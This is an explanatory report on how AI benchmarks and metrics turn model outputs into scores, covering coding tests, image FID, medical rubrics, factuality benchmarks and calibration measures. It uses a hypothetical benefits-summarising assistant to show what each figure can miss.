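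The score therefore depends heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure assumes that someone can pick out the working attempt, which usually requires the tests, so a user who sees only one suggestion needs a figure measured on single suggestions. For a version of Codex with extra training, a hundred attempts included a working one for 77.5% of problems, but the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability worked for only 44.5%.

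Execution also depends on good tests, and good tests are hard to write. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro are two widely used benchmarks in which AI agents change real software projects. OpenAI has audited both:

- In OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the company examined about a quarter of the benchmark, choosing problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected working solutions.
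- OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned, while others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed.

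Tests that are too strict lower the score and tests that are too lenient raise it, so a reader cannot tell from the final percentage whether it is too high or too low. Even perfect tests of what a program does would miss many other qualities, and *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists security, readability and ease of maintenance among them.

Outside programming, the method works wherever a computer can check the result. If the benefits assistant calculated a weekly payment, the provider could compare it with the payment due under the benefit rules. The provider could not check the assistant's written explanation this way.

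### Comparing sets of images

A request for "a street in the rain" has no correct picture. CEN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft European standard from March 2026 on evaluating computer vision, accepts that image generation has no unique right answer and instead compares generated images as a group with real ones. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), one of the measures it describes, works as follows:

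1. Collect a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones.
2. Run each image through a trained image-recognition network, usually one called Inception v3, and record a list of numbers (features) from one of its last layers.
3. For each set, calculate the average of each feature (the vector μ) and how the features vary, separately and together (the covariance matrix Σ).
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets:

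FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term measures how far apart the averages are. The second measures how differently the two sets vary (Tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). A lower score is better, and zero means the sets have the same averages and covariances.

With one feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. If the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 1, the FID is (5 − 5)² + (2 − 1)² = 1, because the generated images vary too little. Since FID depends on both the mean and the spread, it is useful for comparing generators on overall realism and diversity.

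FID gives no information about any single image. A single image has no spread, and one image in a large set barely affects the average. In the example above, suppose that 10,000 generated images match the real ones perfectly, then one changes from 5 to 15, five standard deviations from the average. The FID rises by less than 0.00001. Nobody could tell from the score if that image showed a hand with seven fingers. FID also doesn't measure whether an image fits the user's request. A generator that returned copies of the real images would get a perfect score of zero.

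### Expert rubrics

A rubric is a marking scheme in which experts list what a good answer to each test question should contain and avoid, and assign points to each item. Answers can be worded in any way, but they lose points for omissions and can lose more for serious errors than for trivial ones.

Suppose caseworkers write a rubric for summaries of one benefits file. They give 5 points for stating the main reason for the recommended decision, 4 for naming every dependant and 3 for the correct last day of work, and deduct 6 for any medical condition that is not in the file. A summary that leaves out one dependent child but is otherwise correct gets 8 out of 12, or 67%. If it also includes an invented medical condition, it gets 2 out of 12, or 17%.

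HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this method to medical advice. It contains 5,000 health conversations and was developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The tested model writes the next reply in each conversation, and another model, GPT-4.1, checks it against each of the physicians' criteria.

Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements on 29,511 cases, each pairing a reply with one criterion, and found that physicians were split in 22.5% of cases. HealthBench's developers had reported agreement of 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and GPT-4.1. Disagreement was more likely when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but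 not when the medical question was uncertain. Clearer test cases might therefore help a little, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

OpenAI published a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It consists of 525 queries from clinicians, and its scores include an adjustment for the length of the reply, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the scores at launch, all for models that have since been superseded:

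| Source of the replies | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

A score of 59 means that replies earned an average of 59% of the rubric points on a deliberately difficult set of questions, not that 59% of the replies were right. According to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in Becker's Physician Leadership, about a third of the examples come from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5. This helps separate strong models from weaker ones, but it makes the score a poor predictor of performance on everyday questions. OpenAI also built the benchmark, and its own product came first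 on it.

A more serious problem is that a rubric covers only what its writers thought of. To test this, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, had OpenAI's o3 answer medical questions from three benchmarks. They then used another model to insert one error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, while leaving the rest unchanged. Clinicians reviewed a sample and judged, in about 80% of their reviews, that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

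The most common result was no change in the score. The researchers calculated how often the original answer scored higher than the altered one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. HealthBench reached only 0.599, and HealthBench Professional was close to chance. One likely reason is that HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, while HealthBench has more than eleven. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the clinicians agreed that these mattered.

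Planted errors may differ from the ones models make naturally, and the original answers may have contained mistakes too. Even so, one would expect this result from the method. If the benefits assistant confused weekly with monthly income, it would lose no points under the caseworkers' rubric above, which has no item for income. Adding items helps only if someone foresees the right ones, and experts' time is expensive. Model-written rubrics are cheaper but less reliable. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised the automated judge's accuracy by about 27%.

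An answer's score also depends on how points are added up. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10. An answer that meets 9 would score 30% under a simple average but zero under this rule.

### Preference votes

Experts can also compare two answers and choose the better one, without writing a rubric. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 practising US physicians compared four AI systems' answers to 620 questions that physicians had asked in real work. Without knowing which system had written which answer, they judged each pair on five qualities, including accuracy. The study collected 1,156 such ratings.

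Voting works well for qualities that are easier to recognise than to define, such as how useful an answer is. It also lets the test use real questions for which nobody has prepared an answer. But the result only shows how one system compares with another. If physicians prefer system A to system B 70% of the time, both may still be dangerously wrong, and A's figure will fall if a better competitor replaces B. A win rate alone therefore does not provide a level of accuracy, which Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

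### Success of the whole task

The last approach is to ignore the individual sentences and check whether the system completed the task. PhysicianBench gives AI agents 100 clinical cases in a simulated electronic records system, where they must find information, take actions and document their work. *InclusionMed* describes the benchmark as having 670 checkpoints, some verified by a program and others graded with a rubric. An agent succeeds on a case only if it passes all of that case's checkpoints.

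Counting a case as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint is a strict standard. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of seven checkpoints will complete the whole case only about 70% of the time. The 70% figure is more useful to a deployer that wants to hand over a complete task, though the 95% may be closer to what a deployer needs if it checks every step anyway.

Someone still has to define success, and different definitions can give very different figures. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes without telling them who or what had written each one. From its main analysis, METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's automated tests, some for poor code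 quality and others because they did not fix the problem or broke other code.

Human reviewers are inconsistent too. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. After METR adjusted for this, the AI models' success rate was still about 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the automated tests. METR does not treat this gap as a fixed limit on what AI can do, because the models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, could not revise their work after feedback.

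For the benefits assistant, the obvious outcome to measure is whether the office makes the right decision. The share of correct decisions would matter most to applicants, but it can hide errors that did not affect the decision. It also depends on the caseworker, because a careful caseworker will correct some of the assistant's mistakes.

### What the figure describes

All of these methods narrow the task until someone can score it. The provider of the benefits assistant could therefore truthfully declare any of the following figures, invented here as examples, for the same version of the product.

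| Declared figure | The narrower task it describes | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 of 0.48 | Using the same words as one caseworker's summary | A misplaced "not" |
| 96% of payment calculations correct | Calculating payments in the test cases | A false statement in the explanation |
| Rubric score of 71% | Covering the points that experts listed | Weekly income reported as monthly |
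| Preferred in 62% of comparisons | Beating one competitor | A mistake that both systems make |
| 90% of cases decided correctly | Reaching the right decision with a caseworker's help | A wrong date that did not affect the decision |

None of these is the task the provider designed the system for, so the provider needs to explain why success at the narrower task is good evidence of success at the real one. Otherwise, a benefits office has to work out for itself how the two tasks differ.

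Some benchmark developers already state the difference. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents find and combine medical evidence. Its documentation explains that the score measures agreement with the conclusions of Cochrane, a publisher of systematic medical reviews, on a small set of items, and that it does not show that any model is safe for clinical use. The benefits assistant's provider could add a similar sentence to its instructions: "This score measures whether summaries include the points on our caseworkers' list, not whether everything else in them is true."

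## How do factuality benchmarks turn text into a percentage?

Factuality benchmarks measure how much of what a model writes is true. Some ask short questions that each have one answer. Others split a long text into claims and check each one. Still others give the model a document and check whether its response uses only information from that document.

Short questions and claim checks usually measure factuality in the strict sense, which is agreement with facts about the world. Tests that supply a document measure groundedness, which is agreement with the material the model received. An output can be grounded but false, as when the benefits assistant copies a wrong date from an employer's letter, or true but ungrounded, as when it states the correct rate of a benefit that the file never mentions. A declared figure of "98% factual" is therefore ambiguous until the provider explains which of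 the two it measured.

### Short questions with one answer

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, explain that they deliberately avoided long text, because a single short answer is much easier to check. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The score comes about as follows:

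1. A human trainer writes a question with one undisputed answer that will not change over time, and links to a web page that supports it. The trainer keeps the question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models is wrong.
2. A second trainer answers the question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI keeps the question only if the two agree. 4,326 questions survived.
3. The tested model answers every question.
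4. A grader, in this case a ChatGPT model with written instructions, compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted.
5. A program calculates the share of all questions that the model answered correctly and the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly, then combines the two in an F-score.

With c correct answers and i incorrect ones out of N questions, the F-score simplifies to:

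F = 2c / (N + c + i)

An abstention (when the model declines to answer) scores better than a wrong answer but worse than a right one. The best model in the 2024 tests, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 42.7% of the questions correctly and had an F-score of 44.8%.

Google researchers later found many faults in SimpleQA. It contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for example, and some of its reference answers were wrong. Their revised version, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), removed near-duplicates, corrected answers and set an acceptable range for numerical answers. It has 1,000 questions, uses GPT-4.1 as the grader and keeps the F-score as the main result.

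Their work also shows how much a score depends on the choice of questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 55.1% on the original set to 58.4% after the cleaning, because the model no longer lost points to faulty questions. The researchers then removed questions that several leading models had all answered correctly, to leave room for improvement, and the score fell to 55.6%. That was the highest of the 13 models they tested in September 2025. People had selected these questions for their difficulty, so the score doesn't mean that Gemini got nearly half of ordinary questions wrong. Models that could search the web scored almost perfectly on the same set.

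Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of the questions. Among the 13 models, it ranked second on the share of attempted questions it got right, seventh on F-score and ninth on the share of all questions it got right. A provider could truthfully quote any of these three measures.

Scores also depend on the test's instructions. The research group Epoch AI runs its own version of the benchmark and reports only the share of all questions answered correctly. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, when models received only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2% of the time. In August 2026 Epoch AI started telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, and it retired the old scores. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined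 fell from 15% to under 1%.

### AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) told models that they should answer only if they were confident and that it was better to abstain than to be wrong. The questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software and other fields. An AI agent wrote them from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones.

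The grader uses four categories. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" is not attempted. With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, the main results are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

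hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that abstains from every question gets zero. Such a model would have ranked fourth of 36 models in November 2025, because only three scored above zero.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of the benchmark, with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and now uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

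Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads version 1.1 with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The difference means that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and declined or only partially answered about 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%.

A model can be 79% accurate and have a 57% hallucination rate, even though the two figures add up to more than 100%, because they are shares of different totals. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, while the hallucination rate is a share of only the questions it fails to answer correctly.

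Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. Another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, was first at 1% in an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's ranking. Small models store fewer facts, so these two probably achieved low rates by declining most questions. A model that knows very little can therefore have a low hallucination rate.

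### The choice of denominator

A model's error rate can depend heavily on what the number of wrong answers is divided by, as two hypothetical models show. Both answer the same 1,000 questions, and none of their answers is partially correct.

| | Model A | Model B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 700 | B |
| Wrong | 100 | 250 | A |
| Abstentions | 300 | 50 | |
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% | B |
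| F-score | 70.6% | 71.8% | B |
| Net score | 50 | 45 | A |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 10% | 25% | A |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 14.3% | 26.3% | A |
| Wrong answers as a share of responses that were not correct | 25% | 83.3% | A |

Model B has higher accuracy but does worse on every error measure. The two combined scores also rank the models differently, because the F-score penalises wrong answers less than the net score, which subtracts a full point for each one.

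The ranking of real models can also depend on whether declined questions count. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, asked 15 models 2,104 short questions without giving them access to search. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%, but o3 declined 1.9% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3%. Of the questions they attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%.

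Each denominator suits a different purpose. An office that wants to know how often its staff will receive false answers should divide by all questions. A caseworker who already has an answer on the screen should divide by attempts to see how often such answers are wrong. Dividing by all responses that were not correct, as AA-Omniscience does, measures how often a model that doesn't give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

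That last measure can get worse when a model improves. Suppose model A learns the answers to 200 of the questions it used to decline. It now has 800 right, 100 wrong and 100 abstentions. It makes as many mistakes as before, but its hallucination rate doubles from 25% to 50%, because those 100 mistakes are now divided by 200 wrong answers and abstentions instead of 400. A deployer that watched only the hallucination rate would conclude that the new version was worse.

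So model A's hallucination rate could be reported as 10%, 14.3% or 25%. A provider that declares such a rate has to give the denominator and the share of questions the system declined. It should also state whether the test instructions encouraged guessing.

### Long text, claim by claim

A biography or a summary makes dozens of claims, so a single mark for the whole text hides a lot. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that ChatGPT packed an average of 4.4 pieces of information into each sentence, and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Their method works as follows:

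1. Choose people who have a Wikipedia page (183 in the original study) and ask the model for a biography of each.
2. Set aside responses in which the model declines.
3. Split each biography into "atomic facts", which are short statements that each contain one piece of information.
4. Remove facts that are irrelevant to the request, and mark each remaining fact as supported or not supported by Wikipedia.
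5. Divide the supported facts in each biography by all its remaining facts, then average the results over all biographies.

At first, people did the checking, which cost about $4 per biography. The researchers then built an automated version that uses a language model to do the splitting and checking. Its estimates differed from the human scores by less than 2%. In 2023 ChatGPT scored 58.3% in the human evaluation. It declined 14.2% of the requests, which didn't affect its score.

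A fact can be true and still count as unsupported. The researchers rechecked 30 unsupported facts written by Perplexity AI, a system that searches the web. Three were marking errors, typically because the information was missing from the person's own Wikipedia page. Five were subjective statements, such as praise copied from a journalist.

The percentage also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose one biography has 5 facts, all supported, and another has 45, of which 36 are supported. FActScore averages the two biographies' scores, 100% and 80%, to get 90%. Counting all 50 facts together gives 41 out of 50, or 82%. Neither method is wrong, but a provider whose system makes most of its mistakes in long texts would get a higher score with the first.

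FActScore measures only precision, the share of stated facts that are supported. A model could get 100% by writing "She was born in France" and stopping there. SAFE, a method developed mainly at Google DeepMind in 2024, tries to fix this. A language model splits the response into facts, drops irrelevant ones, and checks the rest with Google Search. The accompanying set of questions, LongFact, contains 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, written by GPT-4. If S facts are supported and N are not, the score is:

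precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

K is the number of supported facts that the tester considers enough. A response that declines to answer scores zero because it contains no supported facts, whereas FActScore leaves it out of the average.

The choice of K can affect the final score more than the text does. The benefits assistant's summary, with 14 true statements and one false one, has a precision of 93% whatever K is, but its final score varies widely with K.

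| K | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 100% | 97% |
| 20 | 70% | 80% |
| 100 | 14% | 24% |

*FactAlign* (2024), a study of how to train models to be more factual, set K to 100. Like SAFE, it also added an instruction to every prompt asking for as many details and examples as possible. That may suit an encyclopedia article, but a caseworker who needs only 14 facts doesn't want 100.

The formula also counts the true facts in a response without checking which ones they are, so "recall" is a slightly inaccurate name for what it measures. If K is 14, the summary above gets full recall even though it omits the applicant's dependent child. Fourteen trivial facts would get the same recall score.

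Both FActScore and SAFE assume that every claim can be checked, which is often untrue outside biographies. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster version, explains that such a claim must describe a single event or state, with whatever details of time and place a checker needs. "She stopped work on 14 March 2026" qualifies, but "Her case deserves sympathy" is not extracted and has no effect on the score.

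VeriScore then searches the web for evidence on each claim and calculates the same kind of F1 score. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that its K is the median number of supported claims in the responses of all the models being compared. This avoids choosing K arbitrarily, but it makes each model's score depend on the other models' responses. If the other models start writing longer responses and the median rises from 14 to 20, the summary's score drops from 97% to 80% even though the summary is unchanged.

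*Only Say What You Know* used GPT-5 to run VeriScore, while FActScore's official program has used GPT-3.5 and its predecessor. Researchers mostly use these methods to compare techniques within one study, and they choose their own grader, evidence and prompts. The results therefore go out of date quickly, and scores from different studies are hard to compare. None of these results reliably shows how the leading models of late 2026 compare.

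### One claim or the whole summary

A provider that has checked every claim can report the share of claims that are correct, or the share of texts in which every claim is correct. If each claim has a 98% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that a 20-claim summary contains no errors is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. For a 50-claim summary, it is about 36%. For 95% of 20-claim summaries to contain no errors, about 99.7% of claims would have to be correct.

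Errors are rarely independent. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were less accurate, and thought this was partly because earlier errors led to further ones. Such errors tend to fall in the same texts, so more texts have no errors than if the same number of errors occurred independently.

A declaration that 98% of claims are correct still limits the share of summaries that can be free of errors. If each summary contains 20 claims, the average is 0.4 errors per summary. The error-free share is lowest, at 60%, when no summary has more than one error, because the errors are then spread across 40% of the summaries. It is highest, at 98%, when every claim is wrong in 2% of the summaries and the rest have no errors.

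As with an agent's checkpoints, the share of correct claims is more useful to an office whose caseworkers check every fact. If caseworkers decide after reading the summary once, the office needs to know how many summaries contain an error, and preferably how many contain a serious one.

### Staying within a document

The FACTS Grounding benchmark (Google DeepMind, 2024) scores each response as a whole. It launched with 1,719 examples, each consisting of a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document. Human contractors wrote the requests, which include summarising, question-answering and rewriting tasks. The documents cover finance, law, medicine, retail and technology, and are up to 32,000 tokens long. This design is the closest to what the benefits assistant does.

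Two decisions determine the score:

- **Does the response address the request?** AI judges mark it ineligible if it is too vague. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) explains that an ineligible response fails even if everything in it is grounded. Without this rule, a model asked why revenue fell could pass by writing that the company "faced challenges".
- **Is every claim grounded?** The judges fail the whole response if the document does not support even one claim that needs support.

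The final score is the share of responses that pass both checks, averaged over the judges. Abstention has no category of its own. A response that declined a reasonable request would normally be ineligible and count as a failure, but on AA-Omniscience it would carry no penalty in the net score.

In December 2025 Google released a second version that kept the same requests but changed the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly revised their instructions. Cheng and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8% for a preview of the same model from June 2025, when the original judges were still in use. The preview and the final model may differ a little, but much of the drop probably comes from stricter judging.

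A pass rate of 74%, which may sound poor for a leading model, would correspond to about 98.5% of claims being grounded if each response had 20 claims, errors were independent and no response was ineligible.

The second version is part of a larger set, the FACTS suite, which has three other parts:

| Part | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 2,104 | Answer short questions from memory |
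| Search | 1,884 | Answer harder questions with a web search tool |
| Multimodal | 1,522 | Answer questions about an image |

The overall FACTS Score is the average of the scores on the four parts. Google DeepMind (2025) published 3,513 of the examples. Kaggle, a company that runs data science competitions, keeps the rest private and does the testing. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score at launch, 68.8%. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, led the Search part with 85.56% and the Parametric part with 78.93% in March 2026 (The Aggregate Digest, *AI Benchmark Digest*, 2026), but those scores are already several model generations old.

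Newer tests apply the same idea to longer professional work. Harvey LAB-AA gives AI agents 120 legal tasks in which they produce the kinds of documents lawyers write. Three AI judges mark each document against a rubric, and Artificial Analysis also checks it against the source files. A task with any "material" hallucination scores zero, even if the document meets every point of the rubric. Unlike FACTS Grounding, this rule tolerates harmless errors, but someone has to decide which errors are material. A wrong date of birth in a benefits file, for example, might affect the outcome in some cases but not others.

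### What the percentages leave out

The strict conditions that make these tests easy to grade also keep many kinds of error out of them.

FActScore ignores omissions, and SAFE and VeriScore account for them only by penalising responses that contain few facts. The eligibility check in FACTS Grounding catches a response that barely addresses the request, but would probably pass a detailed summary that left out one dependent child. FACTS Multimodal detects omissions better because people listed the essential facts for each image in advance. A response must cover those facts and must not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of cases and avoided contradictions in 58.8%, but did both in only 46.9%. The combined figure would have been much harder to estimate from a test that checked only for false claims.

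FActScore gives every fact equal weight, so it does not penalize misleading emphasis. A summary could devote ten true sentences to an applicant's hobbies and one to the disability their claim depends on, and still score 100%.

The contractors who wrote FACTS Grounding avoided requests that needed mathematics or logical reasoning. In SimpleQA Verified, only 3.7% of questions may need any reasoning, such as calculating the difference between two dates. A benefits assistant might correctly report an applicant's income and the legal limit but wrongly conclude that the income is below the limit. A test of individual facts may catch that false conclusion, but it would not show whether the assistant can apply the rule reliably.

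VeriScore would not extract advice such as "The office should refuse this claim", because it doesn't describe an event or a state. Yet the recommendation is the part of the output most likely to affect the applicant.

SimpleQA requires each question to have a single undisputed answer. For FACTS Parametric, annotators marked an answer as inaccurate if online sources conflicted, and the question stayed in the benchmark only if someone could correct the answer. A high score on either benchmark therefore doesn't show how a model handles medical reports that contradict each other.

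SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers may change, and FACTS Search had reviewers judge whether each answer was likely to stay the same for the next five years. Benefit rates often change every year. A model that gave last year's rates could do very well on all these benchmarks and still give a caseworker the wrong amount.

Most of these exclusions are reasonable, since a benchmark with disputed or outdated answers would be worse. But they limit the score to the part of the job that is easiest to check.

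### How far the benchmarks agree

It would matter less which factuality benchmark a provider chose if all of them ranked models in roughly the same order. Benchmarks of the same kind agree closely. Eight models have scores on both SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric, which consist of short questions that the model answers from memory. The six most accurate models are in the same order on both, and the last two swap places. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience v1.1 and found a correlation of 0.991.

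Tests of different kinds agree much less. The table shows scores and ranks for five of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested on the whole FACTS suite in 2025.

| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% (4th) | 76.4% (1st) | 83.8% (1st) | 46.1% (2nd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% (1st) | 63.2% (2nd) | 63.9% (13th) | 46.9% (1st) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% (2nd) | 30.7% (9th) | 60.0% (15th) | 41.0% (6th) |
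| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8% (6th) | 29.0% (11th) | 74.5% (5th) | 31.1% (12th) |
| o3 | 36.2% (14th) | 57.1% (4th) | 74.8% (4th) | 39.9% (8th) |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) is 0.28 between Grounding and Parametric, 0.23 between Parametric and Search, and only 0.04 between Grounding and Search. Multimodal has a higher correlation with Grounding and Parametric, about 0.54 for each, but not with Search (−0.10). Fifteen models are too few for precise estimates, and many come from the same families. Some of the differences in ranking may also reflect how often each model declines to answer, since that affects scores on each part differently.

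Song and colleagues used VeriScore to test long texts from 16 models and found that a model's score on one task, such as writing biographies, did not necessarily correlate with its score on another, such as answering questions at length. Wei and colleagues left open whether models that answer short questions correctly also write accurate long texts.

A company that built the benefits assistant on o3 could truthfully have advertised that the model ranked fourth out of 15 for factual answers from memory or from web search. But o3 ranked fourteenth on Grounding, the test most like summarising a benefits file.

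## What do confidence and calibration measures add?

A benchmark score describes a system's average performance, but a caseworker also needs to know which statements are likely to be wrong. A system can help by attaching a confidence to each answer, such as "90%". Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. In a perfectly calibrated system, the two match at every confidence level, so 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

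### Two measures and their limits

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which also appears in a draft European standard. A tester sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and correctness in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − share correct in bin|

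Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 60 of them at 90% confidence and 40 at 60% confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.08, so the stated confidence is off by eight percentage points on average. But the result depends on the bins. If the tester put all 100 answers into one bin, the average confidence would be 78% and the share correct 74%, so the ECE would fall to 0.04. This is because the overconfidence in one group would partly cancel the underconfidence in the other.

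A system can also have a low ECE when its confidence scores are useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones. If the same system stated 74% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be zero, because 74 of the 100 answers are correct.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence p and the result y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

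Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better. A system gets its best expected score by stating the true probability that each answer is correct, so it gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence. The table shows both measures for four ways of stating confidence in the same 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for the first group, 60% for the second | 0.08 | 0.194 |
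| 80% for the first group, 65% for the second | 0 | 0.187 |
| 74% for every answer | 0 | 0.192 |
| 100% for every correct answer, 0% for every wrong one | 0 | 0 |

The three rows with the same ECE have different Brier scores. But the Brier score also improves when a system gets more answers right. A system that is correct 95% of the time and states 95% for every answer scores 0.048, although its confidence figures are as uninformative as the constant 74%. Readers therefore need the system's accuracy alongside its Brier score to interpret it.

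The second row shows that a provider can often fix calibration without changing any answers. *Temperature scaling*, a popular method for classifiers, divides the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. The developer chooses that number using a separate set of graded examples. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration was getting worse even as networks made fewer errors, and that temperature scaling was often the most effective remedy.

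### Getting a confidence from free text

A melanoma detector calculates a probability for each of its two classes. A language model calculates probabilities for tokens, and none of these is the probability that a summary is correct.

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording, which can be lower than the probability of the answer it expresses. Suppose a model asked for the applicant's last day of work would write "14 March" 40% of the time, "March 14" 30%, "the 14th of March" 20% and "4 March" 10%. The most likely wording has a probability of only 40%, but the model would give the same date 90% of the time. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that token probabilities mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing. Many commercial providers also don't let customers see token probabilities.

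A tester can instead ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. This works with any chatbot, but the stated confidence is also generated text and may not match the signs of accuracy in the model's internal activity. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one pattern of internal activity that tracked whether answers were accurate and another that tracked stated confidence. The two patterns were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Training can make stated confidence more informative. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model was rewarded for justified confidence and penalised for confident errors. Its remaining errors then mostly came with low confidence, and its reasoning was no less accurate.

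Another approach is to ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree. Because the answers will vary in wording, a program has to decide which ones mean the same thing. Semantic entropy builds on this idea. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) sets out three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model trained to recognise implication makes this judgement.
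3. Add up the probability of each group and calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the groups:

entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

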